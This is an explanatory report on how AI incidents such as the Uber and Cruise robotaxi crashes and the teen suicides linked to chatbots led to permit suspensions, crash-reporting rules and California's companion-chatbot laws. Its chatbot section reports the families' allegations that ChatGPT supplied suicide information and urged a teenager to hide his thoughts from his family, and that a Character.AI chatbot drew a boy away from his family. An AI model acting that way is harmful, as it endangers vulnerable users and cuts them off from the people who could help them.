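# How AI incidents change regulation and public opinion, and how scenario models represent it

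## From an AI incident to a new rule: the steps and the terms

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and the company immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. Regulators in several states opened investigations and the rest of the industry scaled back, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues recount in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change what the public wants, what governments require and what developers do next, and those changes affect how much harm comes later.

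An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, in use or under test, caused or nearly caused harm, outside what its operator intended or the law allows. Definitions vary. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, omits the last condition and counts any case where AI caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, includes even weapons that work exactly as their makers intended. A *warning shot* is an incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action against it. A warning shot may still change nothing, and researchers disagree about whether such early harms help at all.

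### The chain and where it breaks

Eight steps lead from one harm to a change in the harms that follow.

1. An AI system causes harm, or nearly does. Some harm never takes the form of an event. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. None of these has a date or a place, so an investigator has nowhere to begin.
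2. Somebody discovers it. Victims may not know that software had any part in what happened to them, and a company that finds a fault in its own tests may keep quiet. In the self-driving cases that Abraham and colleagues examined, an average of 170 days passed between the event and the report, though a few very late reports probably pull that figure up. A *delay* is the time between an incident and a given response to it, such as disclosure, a company's measure, a law or the law's entry into force.
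3. Somebody attributes it. *Attribution* is the judgement that AI caused this particular harm, and whose system it was. Hoffmann requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Outsiders usually cannot tell which model lies beneath a product, and where a person and a machine share control, each side can blame the other.
4. Journalists cover it. They pass over many harms that are undramatic or that hurt people one at a time.
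5. Opinion or salience changes. *Salience* is how much an issue weighs with people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may have favoured strict rules on AI for years without ever letting it decide her vote; an incident can leave her opinion where it was and raise its weight. The added weight may be gone by the time a legislature meets.
6. Officials act, by opening an investigation, suspending a permit or passing a law. They need somebody to act upon. Abraham and colleagues point out that self-driving cars belong to a few companies with permits, whereas programmers had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator took charge of it, and nobody can recall the copies.
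7. Developers change their conduct. The developers that matter most for the largest dangers are *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A new law may ask nothing new of them.
8. The rate of later incidents changes. It may not, if the measure misses the cause, or if people's use of the system grows faster than the risk of each use falls.

The steps do not always follow this order. Uber stopped its cars without waiting for a law, so it went almost directly from the second step to the seventh.

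When the eighth step affects the first, the steps form a *feedback loop*, a chain of causes that returns to its start. A balancing loop counteracts the initial change, as when incidents lead to rules that reduce incidents. A reinforcing loop amplifies it. For example, companies might respond to bad publicity by disclosing less, so regulators would learn less and more faults would reach the public. Delay can make even a balancing loop ineffective, because a rule that arrives three years late may apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

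People who write scenarios or equations about AI have to decide which parts of the loop to represent. An *exogenous* element is one the author puts in from outside, such as a disaster set in a particular month of a story. An *endogenous* element comes out of the model's own variables, as when incidents rise with the number of users and fall with the strictness of inspection. A model with only exogenous incidents can represent how a disaster affects policy, but not how that policy affects later disasters.

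### Safer development and slower development

*Safer development* means that the expected harm from AI at a given level of capability falls. Slower development means only that capability arrives later, and either can happen without the other.

Car regulation is an old example of improving safety without restricting the pace of development. By 1966, traffic was killing about 50,000 people a year in the United States. Until then, Lupo writes, safety policy had aimed to prevent collisions through better roads, trained drivers and traffic rules. From the late 1960s, regulators accepted that some collisions were unavoidable and expected manufacturers to protect the people inside with seat belts and, later, airbags. The new requirements changed what a car had to contain but did not limit how many cars a company could build or how fast it could improve them.

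Self-driving cars may be repeating the pattern. Abraham and colleagues found that between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in California stayed flat while the rate per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. The evidence for this decline is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the underlying rate were not changing (p = 0.274).

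The same data hint that reduced testing can lower collisions without making the driving software safer. The state's collision reports show a break in April 2020, which Abraham and colleagues think probably reflects changes to testing during the pandemic. If companies simply drove less that spring, collisions fell without any improvement in the software. Uber's suspension in 2018 raises the same difficulty. A suspension prevents collisions while the cars are off the road, but whether they return safer depends on what the engineers do in the meantime.

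### Five theories and what they imply for AI

Most of the theory about the middle of the chain comes from political scientists who studied oil spills, earthquakes and poverty programmes. John Kingdon's 1984 book described three streams of activity, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises as the recognition that something is a problem for government, the development of proposals (the strongest are technically sound and easy to carry out), and the political climate of elections, lobbying and public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a rule can pass. An incident supplies only the problem, so on Kingdon's account legislators will pass an AI rule soon afterwards only if somebody has already drafted one. Because the draft predates the incident, the rule may not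 fit the new harm well.

Kingdon also coined the term *focusing event* for the push that makes officials notice a problem, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience. Birkland considers this too broad. His 1997 definition, as reported in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), covers events that are sudden and fairly rary, that do harm or reveal possible harm, that concentrate it on one place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same moment. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and that interest groups then often tried to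 expand or contain the issue.

A fatal robotaxi crash fits the definition well. Gradual harm to chatbot users does not fit until one case becomes public. A fault that a company finds in its own laboratory fails the last condition, because officials learn of it later and in the company's words. After an AI incident, the developer is also likely to call it a freak event, and its critics are likely to call it typical. DeLeo and colleagues note that a claim of unforeseeability moves the blame from people to chance. They also caution that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience with a problem accumulates, so the third incident of a kind is more likely to produce a law than the first. They add that attention can be high without leading to any change, as often happens after American school shootings, when opposing groups flood the debate with rival accounts of the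 problem.

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was concerned with what happens to attention afterwards. His *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

- experts worry while the public does not;
- the public discovers the problem with alarm, and with confidence that someone can fix it quickly;
- people realise what a solution would cost them;
- interest declines;
- the issue passes into a long aftermath with occasional revivals.

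According to Downs, problems are prone to the issue-attention cycle if they hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Harm from a popular AI product easily meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third once the news stops showing pictures of it. If Downs is right, attention to an AI incident will fade with the problem largely unsolved.

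Downs also thought that the agencies and programmes governments create at the peak of public concern usually outlast it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. This activity peaked with public concern or just after it. In five fields with data from before and after their busiest decade, including welfare and transport, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before. Peters and Hogwood concede that reorganisation is an imperfect sign of policy, because a government can move an office without changing its work. Still, an AI regulator founded in the weeks of alarm after an incident would probably survive once public concern faded.

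In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues used the term *social amplification of risk* for the way news media, experts, officials and ordinary conversation make a danger seem larger or smaller to the public. The effects on trust, sales and law may then have little to do with how many people were hurt. Lupo lists amplification among the factors that determine how much an accident changes the regulation of a technology, along with experts' role in spreading information and the intensity of press coverage. For AI, amplification implies that one death on video could lead to a stronger rule than ten thousand loan applications wrongly refused by an algorithm.

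The fifth theory concerns demand. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, and his model of *thermostatic opinion* comes down to a subtraction:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. An incident raises P*, which raises R. A new law raises P, which lowers R even though P* has not changed. Support for "more regulation of AI" should therefore rise after an incident and fall after a law, provided people notice the law.

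Downs and Wlezien both give reasons to expect a falling line on a chart of public opinion, and the two explanations are easy to confuse. If attention has moved on, as Downs describes, few people will name AI as an important problem, even in places that passed no law, but people will still ask for stricter rules when a pollster raises the subject. If Wlezien's thermostat is at work, demand for stricter rules will itself fall, mainly where a law has passed.

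### Counting incidents

Checking any of these predictions requires a count of incidents. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project. According to Hoffmann, it started in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. One entry can cover several separate harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs another database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Lupo compared three public databases, including the AI Incident Database, and all three drew their cases from media coverage.

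That matters because a count of news reports mixes three quantities, which Abraham and colleagues separate. As a rough formula:

reported incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms that somebody reports

A rising incident count may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in incidents. After a famous incident, reporters look for similar cases, so the count can rise in the months after a new rule takes effect and make the rule look useless. Hoffmann warns of a related bias towards cases that grab attention or touch on a current debate.

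The size of the problem can be measured in California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based entries for January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. They count 85 months in a period that has 74, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Part of the gap must come from minor scrapes that companies must report but newspapers ignore, but the news still gave almost no indication of whether collisions were rising or falling.

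Because AI incidents cannot be counted exactly, Abraham and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology. Health agencies in the COVID-19 pandemic could not count cases exactly either, so they sorted outbreaks into phases instead. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for any type of AI incident: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The procedure corrects incident counts for late reports, divides them by a measure of use such as miles driven, adjusts for public attention with Google search data where needed, and assigns a phase based on the level and trend of the result. Each phase is matched to a type of response, from early monitoring to audits and enforcement. Compared with a raw count, the phases make it easier for officials to judge whether a kind of harm is spreading or under control.

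The procedure cannot compensate for poor data. When Abraham and colleagues ran the classification separately on the news-based and the mandatory records, the two gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. They conclude that a panel of experts has to make the final decision. In their study of deepfakes, they overrode their own six-phase criteria, which classified deepfakes since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated". They chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure reduced the harm.

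One of their findings bears directly on Downs. In the news-based series, the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and the Uber car in 2018 each set off rapid growth, and the series returned to its usual level within six to twelve months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the return to the industry's exposure to regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. But reporters losing interest would produce the same pattern, and the series tracks real collisions too poorly to show which explanation is right.

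### Telling cause from coincidence

A rule that comes after an incident may owe nothing to it. Three checks help.

One way to check whether an incident led to a rule is to ask whether work on the rule began before the incident. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, oil-spill legislation had been stuck in Congress for years. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill cannot have produced the existing proposals, but it may well have brought about the vote. An incident can therefore still influence a rule that was already in progress, but the claim is then about the rule's timing rather than its content.

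The next step is to check whether the documents cite the incident. These include the text of the law, the hearing records, the order suspending a permit, and the company's own announcement. If none of them cites it, the case that the incident caused the change is weak. If they do, the case is stronger but not conclusive, because Kingdon's theory predicts that advocates will attach a recent disaster to a measure they already wanted.

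The hardest check is to find out what happened where no such incident occurred. If a neighbouring state passed the same rule in the same months without a similar death, something else may have prompted both legislatures to act. Or the neighbour may have learned from the first state's disaster, which DeLeo and colleagues say happens. After the Uber crash, companies that had caused no deaths also cut back. A similar rule in a neighbouring state is strong evidence that the incident didn't cause the first state's rule only if the neighbour acted first.

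## Robotaxi crashes and the suspension of permits

Two crashes each led to the suspension of a company's self-driving cars from public roads within a month. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco and seriously injured her. Neither suspension needed a new law. The table gives times in days since each crash.

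| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 18 March 2018 | 2 October 2023 |
| State suspends the company | day 8 | day 22 |
| Company halts its cars nationwide | day 1 | day 24 |
| Main investigation report | day 611 | day 115 |
| Return to public roads | day 277, with two operators | only with human drivers |
| Federal fines | none | days 364 and 409 |
| End of the programme | day 995 | day 435 |

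### What Uber changed before its cars returned

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and put one employee in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The system classified her at various moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

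By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only reduce the severity of a crash. The operator had to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

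The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

The NTSB's record of what Uber's engineers did during the suspension is useful evidence on safer development. When testing resumed in Pittsburgh, the software could predict that a pedestrian might cross in the middle of a block, and it braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the damage. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Two people sat in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have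 started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

That simulation came from Uber, and it tested the software on the one crash that everybody at the company had studied. The other changes are harder to discount, since an extra operator and a working emergency brake help in situations nobody has foreseen. Uber's cars also resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with up to 45 in Tempe, so the danger fell partly because they were attempting less. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

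### What Cruise left out

In San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian, knocked her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car could not avoid striking her. By Cruise's own account, the car then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

Blame for the crash therefore had two parts, and Cruise concentrated on the part that favoured it. The company and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Fortune (2024) reports the firm's finding that Cruise was so fixated on blaming the human driver that it showed journalists an incomplete video. Cruise meant to show regulators the full video, but poor internet connections sometimes prevented this. Cruise staff did not tell regulators in those meetings that the car had dragged the woman, because they preferred to let the video "speak for itself".

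California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that it learned of the dragging from another agency, but Cruise insisted that it had shared the video promptly. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the report's conclusion that the evidence to date "does not establish" that leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. But the firm described Cruise's approach to disclosure as passive and not transparent.

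California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for suspending the permits: misrepresentation of safety information, the cars' performance, conduct that made testing an unreasonable risk, and the need for immediate action. The DMV's response to an earlier crash suggests it might have done less if Cruise had described the October dragging on the first day. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in August, the DMV halved the company's driverless fleet and let the rest continue, according to *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) by the retail trade association NACS. The comparison is imperfect because the October injury was more serious. Still, a regulator that depends on a company's reports has more reason to stop every car once it doubts those reports.

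The fines came much later and were small. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, settled for $112,500. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, imposed $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and the Justice Department imposed $500,000 after Cruise admitted filing a false one. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. When it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. The crash does not fully explain that decision, but Cruise was badly placed to compete after being barred from its main market for over a year.

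### Why a permit can be suspended in weeks

The DMV's rules already listed the grounds for suspension, and the department could act on them immediately, without proving a crime or waiting for the full investigation. A suspension also shifts the burden of proof to the company, because its cars stay off the road until it satisfies the department. The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension and gave the company steps to complete before it could apply for reinstatement.

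Arizona acted even faster than California, although it had issued Uber no permit. Its governor instructed the state's transport department to stop Uber's tests. Acting this fast requires an official who controls access to the roads, and a permit system is one way to provide that control. But Arizona had never required an application for tests with a person in the car, so it had no conditions to tighten afterwards. The NTSB found in November 2019 that any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had done.

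Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded differently. A state task force had been working on self-driving cars since 2016 and published testing guidance in July 2018, four months after the crash. Under the guidance, any test above 25 miles an hour should have a second operator or a single operator with enhanced training. Task force members told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the document. Their account is good evidence that the crash shaped some of the guidance, though it cannot explain why Pennsylvania wrote guidance at all, since the work had begun earlier. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied.

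California approved its rules for cars with no one inside before the Tempe crash, so they were not a response to it, although they took effect weeks afterward, in April 2018. They allowed more than the old rules had.

Less than eight weeks before the Cruise crash, the CPUC authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the commission to require proof of safety first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

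### Fear of self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. The survey's best-known figure is the share of drivers who say they are afraid to ride in one.

Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that the share of people too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent in December. It rose to 73 percent by April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. AAA telephoned about 1,000 adults for each of the last two surveys, and a ten-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of that size.

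It is less certain that the Tempe crash caused the rise. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, points to several prominent crashes in those months. Two were fatal, the one in Tempe and one five days later involving a Tesla using its driver-assistance system. In 2019, 71 percent of drivers were still afraid, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, so most of the increase lasted a year. Even so, fewer drivers were afraid after the Tempe crash than in early 2017, before any self-driving test car had killed anyone.

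AAA then changed its survey method, and drivers now say whether they are afraid of self-driving cars, unsure about them or trust them. AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* treats only the results from 2021 onwards as comparable.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| 2024, first after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

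Teslarati gives the values up to 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the last one. The 13-point jump came at least eight months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and fear was slightly lower in the first survey after the crash. The crash ended the company's driverless service but had no visible effect on the national survey results. Fear may have risen briefly in October and subsided before AAA asked again, which an annual survey would miss. The fall to 61 percent is also uncertain, because Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points.

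The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey that puts the same questions to about 2,000 people each year. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in fully self-driving cars to prevent crashes declined over the period, as did comfort with robotaxis. Trust in systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision rose, as did comfort with driverless trains, so the decline did not extend to automation in general. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxi crashes and traffic violations may have shaped these views, but it did not test this. The decline was gradual over six years, which fits an accumulation of bad news better than a single shock.

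Direct experience may work in the opposite direction. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71 percent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among people who had tried it, 40 percent were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 percent of those who had not, though people who are already comfortable are more likely to try one. In a survey by the car-market firm Cox Automotive, 83 percent of riders said their view had improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Cox also found that about one in five Americans had used a robotaxi, roughly four times Pew's 5 percent. A few months of expansion is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and Pew's number is safer because its panel is large and nationally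 representative.

All these questions measure how people feel about riding in a driverless car. They reveal little about how much the issue matters to them or what they want from government. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 78 percent of respondents would require companies to report crashes to the federal Transportation Department. The group commissioned the poll and campaigns for such rules. Federal regulators had been requiring crash reports since 2021.

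### The federal crash-reporting order

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged NHTSA to require safety plans from developers before testing and to evaluate each plan, but the plans remained voluntary. In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes. The order came more than three years after Tempe, so the timing alone does not show that the crash led to it.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers fully self-driving cars and cars whose driver-assistance system both steers and controls speed. A company must report a crash if the system was active in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't avoid reporting because the software handed over control at the last moment. The original version required a report within one day for crashes with a death, a hospital visit, an injured pedestrian, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars went into a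 monthly report. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and again in 2023. A third amendment, in force since June 2025, allows five days for the serious cases and no longer requires reports of many minor ones, including self-driving crashes with under $1,000 of property damage.

The order gave NHTSA a national record of crashes that did not depend on journalists, and it let the government penalise companies for withholding information. The federal fines against Cruise were for reports that omitted the dragging, so the government did not first have to settle how safe the cars were. Reports filed under the order also helped NHTSA investigate Tesla's Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention.

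The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator records every scrape, but a carmaker may hear of a crash only when an owner complains.

Reporting rules can make driving more dangerous if they measure the wrong thing. California requires companies to report each time the software disengages and a human takes over. The NTSB relays a criticism that a developer could report fewer disengagements by making its software keep driving longer in situations it cannot handle.

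### Waymo after its rival closed

The suspension removed Cruise but did not slow the robotaxi industry for long. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco. The DMV left Waymo's permits in place, and in March 2024, five months after the Cruise crash, the CPUC let it expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. Waymo was providing about 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. In October 2026, Marketplace counted over a dozen US cities with robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox or similar companies.

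Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 percent. Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

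Waymo produced or co-produced all of these figures. Outsiders can check much of the crash count, because Waymo has to report the same crashes to NHTSA, but the mileage data comes largely from the company. The human crash rate is also partly an estimate, because people never report many small collisions and researchers must estimate how many are missing. These weaknesses don't seem large enough to erase a gap of 80 or 90 percent. But 127 million miles is too few to show whether Waymo's cars kill people less often, because the US has only a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles.

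Waymo's record shows little sign that the Cruise crash made the company's cars safer. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the 7.1 million miles they had driven by the end of October 2023, the month of the Cruise crash. Two years later the corresponding reduction was about 80 percent. The methods changed in between, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline, but Waymo's advantage existed before Cruise closed. If robotaxis as a group became safer after 2023, some of the improvement may be because the average no longer included Cruise's cars.

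Waymo's faults have since led to a milder response than suspension. In late 2025, after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, Waymo recalled the software on its fleet of about 3,000 vehicles and kept them in service. A software recall can correct every car within days, faster than ordinary vehicles can be repaired. But the school district in Austin, Texas, said its bus cameras had recorded further violations after Waymo installed an update meant to stop them.

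## Teenage suicides and the laws on companion chatbots

California's DMV took Cruise's cars off the road by withdrawing its permits. No American agency issues permits for chatbots, so families responded to the deaths by suing, and legislators based bills on their allegations. California has passed two such laws. Sewell Setzer's death in Florida prompted the first, in 2025, and the second, in 2026, is named after Adam Raine.

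### What the families allege and how the companies answer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot personalities for one another. Nearly eight months later his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She said that the company lacked proper safeguards to prevent her son from forming a relationship with a chatbot that led him to withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). Google had rehired the founders shortly before the suit, but said that Character.AI was a separate company whose model it had no part in designing or managing (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle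 lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November a court approved the bidding rules for a sale, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The lawsuits were probably only part of the trouble, since *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) also describes a struggle for revenue and the loss of the founders and dozens of employees to Google in 2024.

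Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They also say that OpenAI could have cut off such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists three claims: wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

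OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. These points do not defeat the parents' case, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still do harm in other messages. OpenAI had conceded in August that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

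At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and says they were on hold until a trial judge was assigned. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* gave OpenAI's denial in the Raine suit but still no verdict.

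Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI is arguing in a Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product. If a California court agreed, the Raines would lose their strict-liability claim, though they could still try to prove negligence.

### Which bill cites which death

California's first law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), had its first committee hearing on 8 April 2025. Sewell's death very likely explains why the bill was introduced. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited the death of "a teenager in Florida" as evidence of the danger, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the case at length, along with that of a 17-year-old in Texas who began to harm himself. Adam's death cannot explain the bill, because the hearing took place more than four months before the Raines sued.

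The same analysis presents the bill's duty to have a protocol for suicidal users as a response to "tragic incidents of self-harm and suicide". It justifies a ban on unpredictable rewards, which can keep people coming back, on the grounds that chatbots are addictive. California already had a law against addictive social-media feeds, and since 2018 it had required some bots to identify themselves. Much of SB 243 therefore adapted older ideas to companion chatbots.

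The committee took its account of Sewell's death from newspaper reports, which relied on his mother's complaint. It had no court findings to rely on. In the Raine case, legislators voted before OpenAI had filed its answer.

On 27 August 2025, the day after the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. He began with Adam's hobbies and his hope of becoming a doctor, then asked that SB 243 continue to cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). Trade groups led by TechNet wanted these systems excluded, arguing that they were much less likely to deceive anyone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had replied in July, in *Companion chatbots* (2025), that people form strong attachments to them too.

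Padilla kept the broad definition, with several exemptions, but lost much else. In his letter, he still listed a rule against addictive engagement as part of the bill, but the version of 4 September had no such rule. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), Assembly amendments also removed independent audits and limited the regular reminders to users whom a company knows to be minors. Legislators weakened the bill despite news of a second death, though that news may have helped Padilla keep the definition.

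Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, 48 days after the Raines sued and almost a year after Garcia did. The law requires every companion chatbot operator to maintain and publish a protocol against self-harm content, including referral to a crisis line. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Hours later, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. According to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), that bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless the companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations.

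Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes the main duties it imposes. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that it was the first American law to require independent child-safety audits of chatbots.

| | SB 243 as of March 2025 | SB 243 as passed | Adam's Law (2026) |
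|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | all users, every three hours | known minors, every three hours; others only if they might be misled | children, at intervals in long sessions |
| Features that encourage heavy use | companies must take steps against them | no rule | for children, notifications off and two hours a day by default |
| Independent audits | yes | no | yes, on child safety |
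| Age check | no | no | yes, unless everyone gets the children's protections |

Legislators dropped the audits in 2025 and restored them a year later. Adam's death is part of the explanation, since the law bears his name and his mother attended the signing. But Newsom signed SB 1119 in a package with several social-media laws, a month after Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement over harm to children. Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from the older dispute over social media, and nobody can say how much of SB 1119 would have passed without it.

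### Companies, federal agencies and other states

OpenAI was the quickest to announce a response. On the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. A separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, followed in August 2026.

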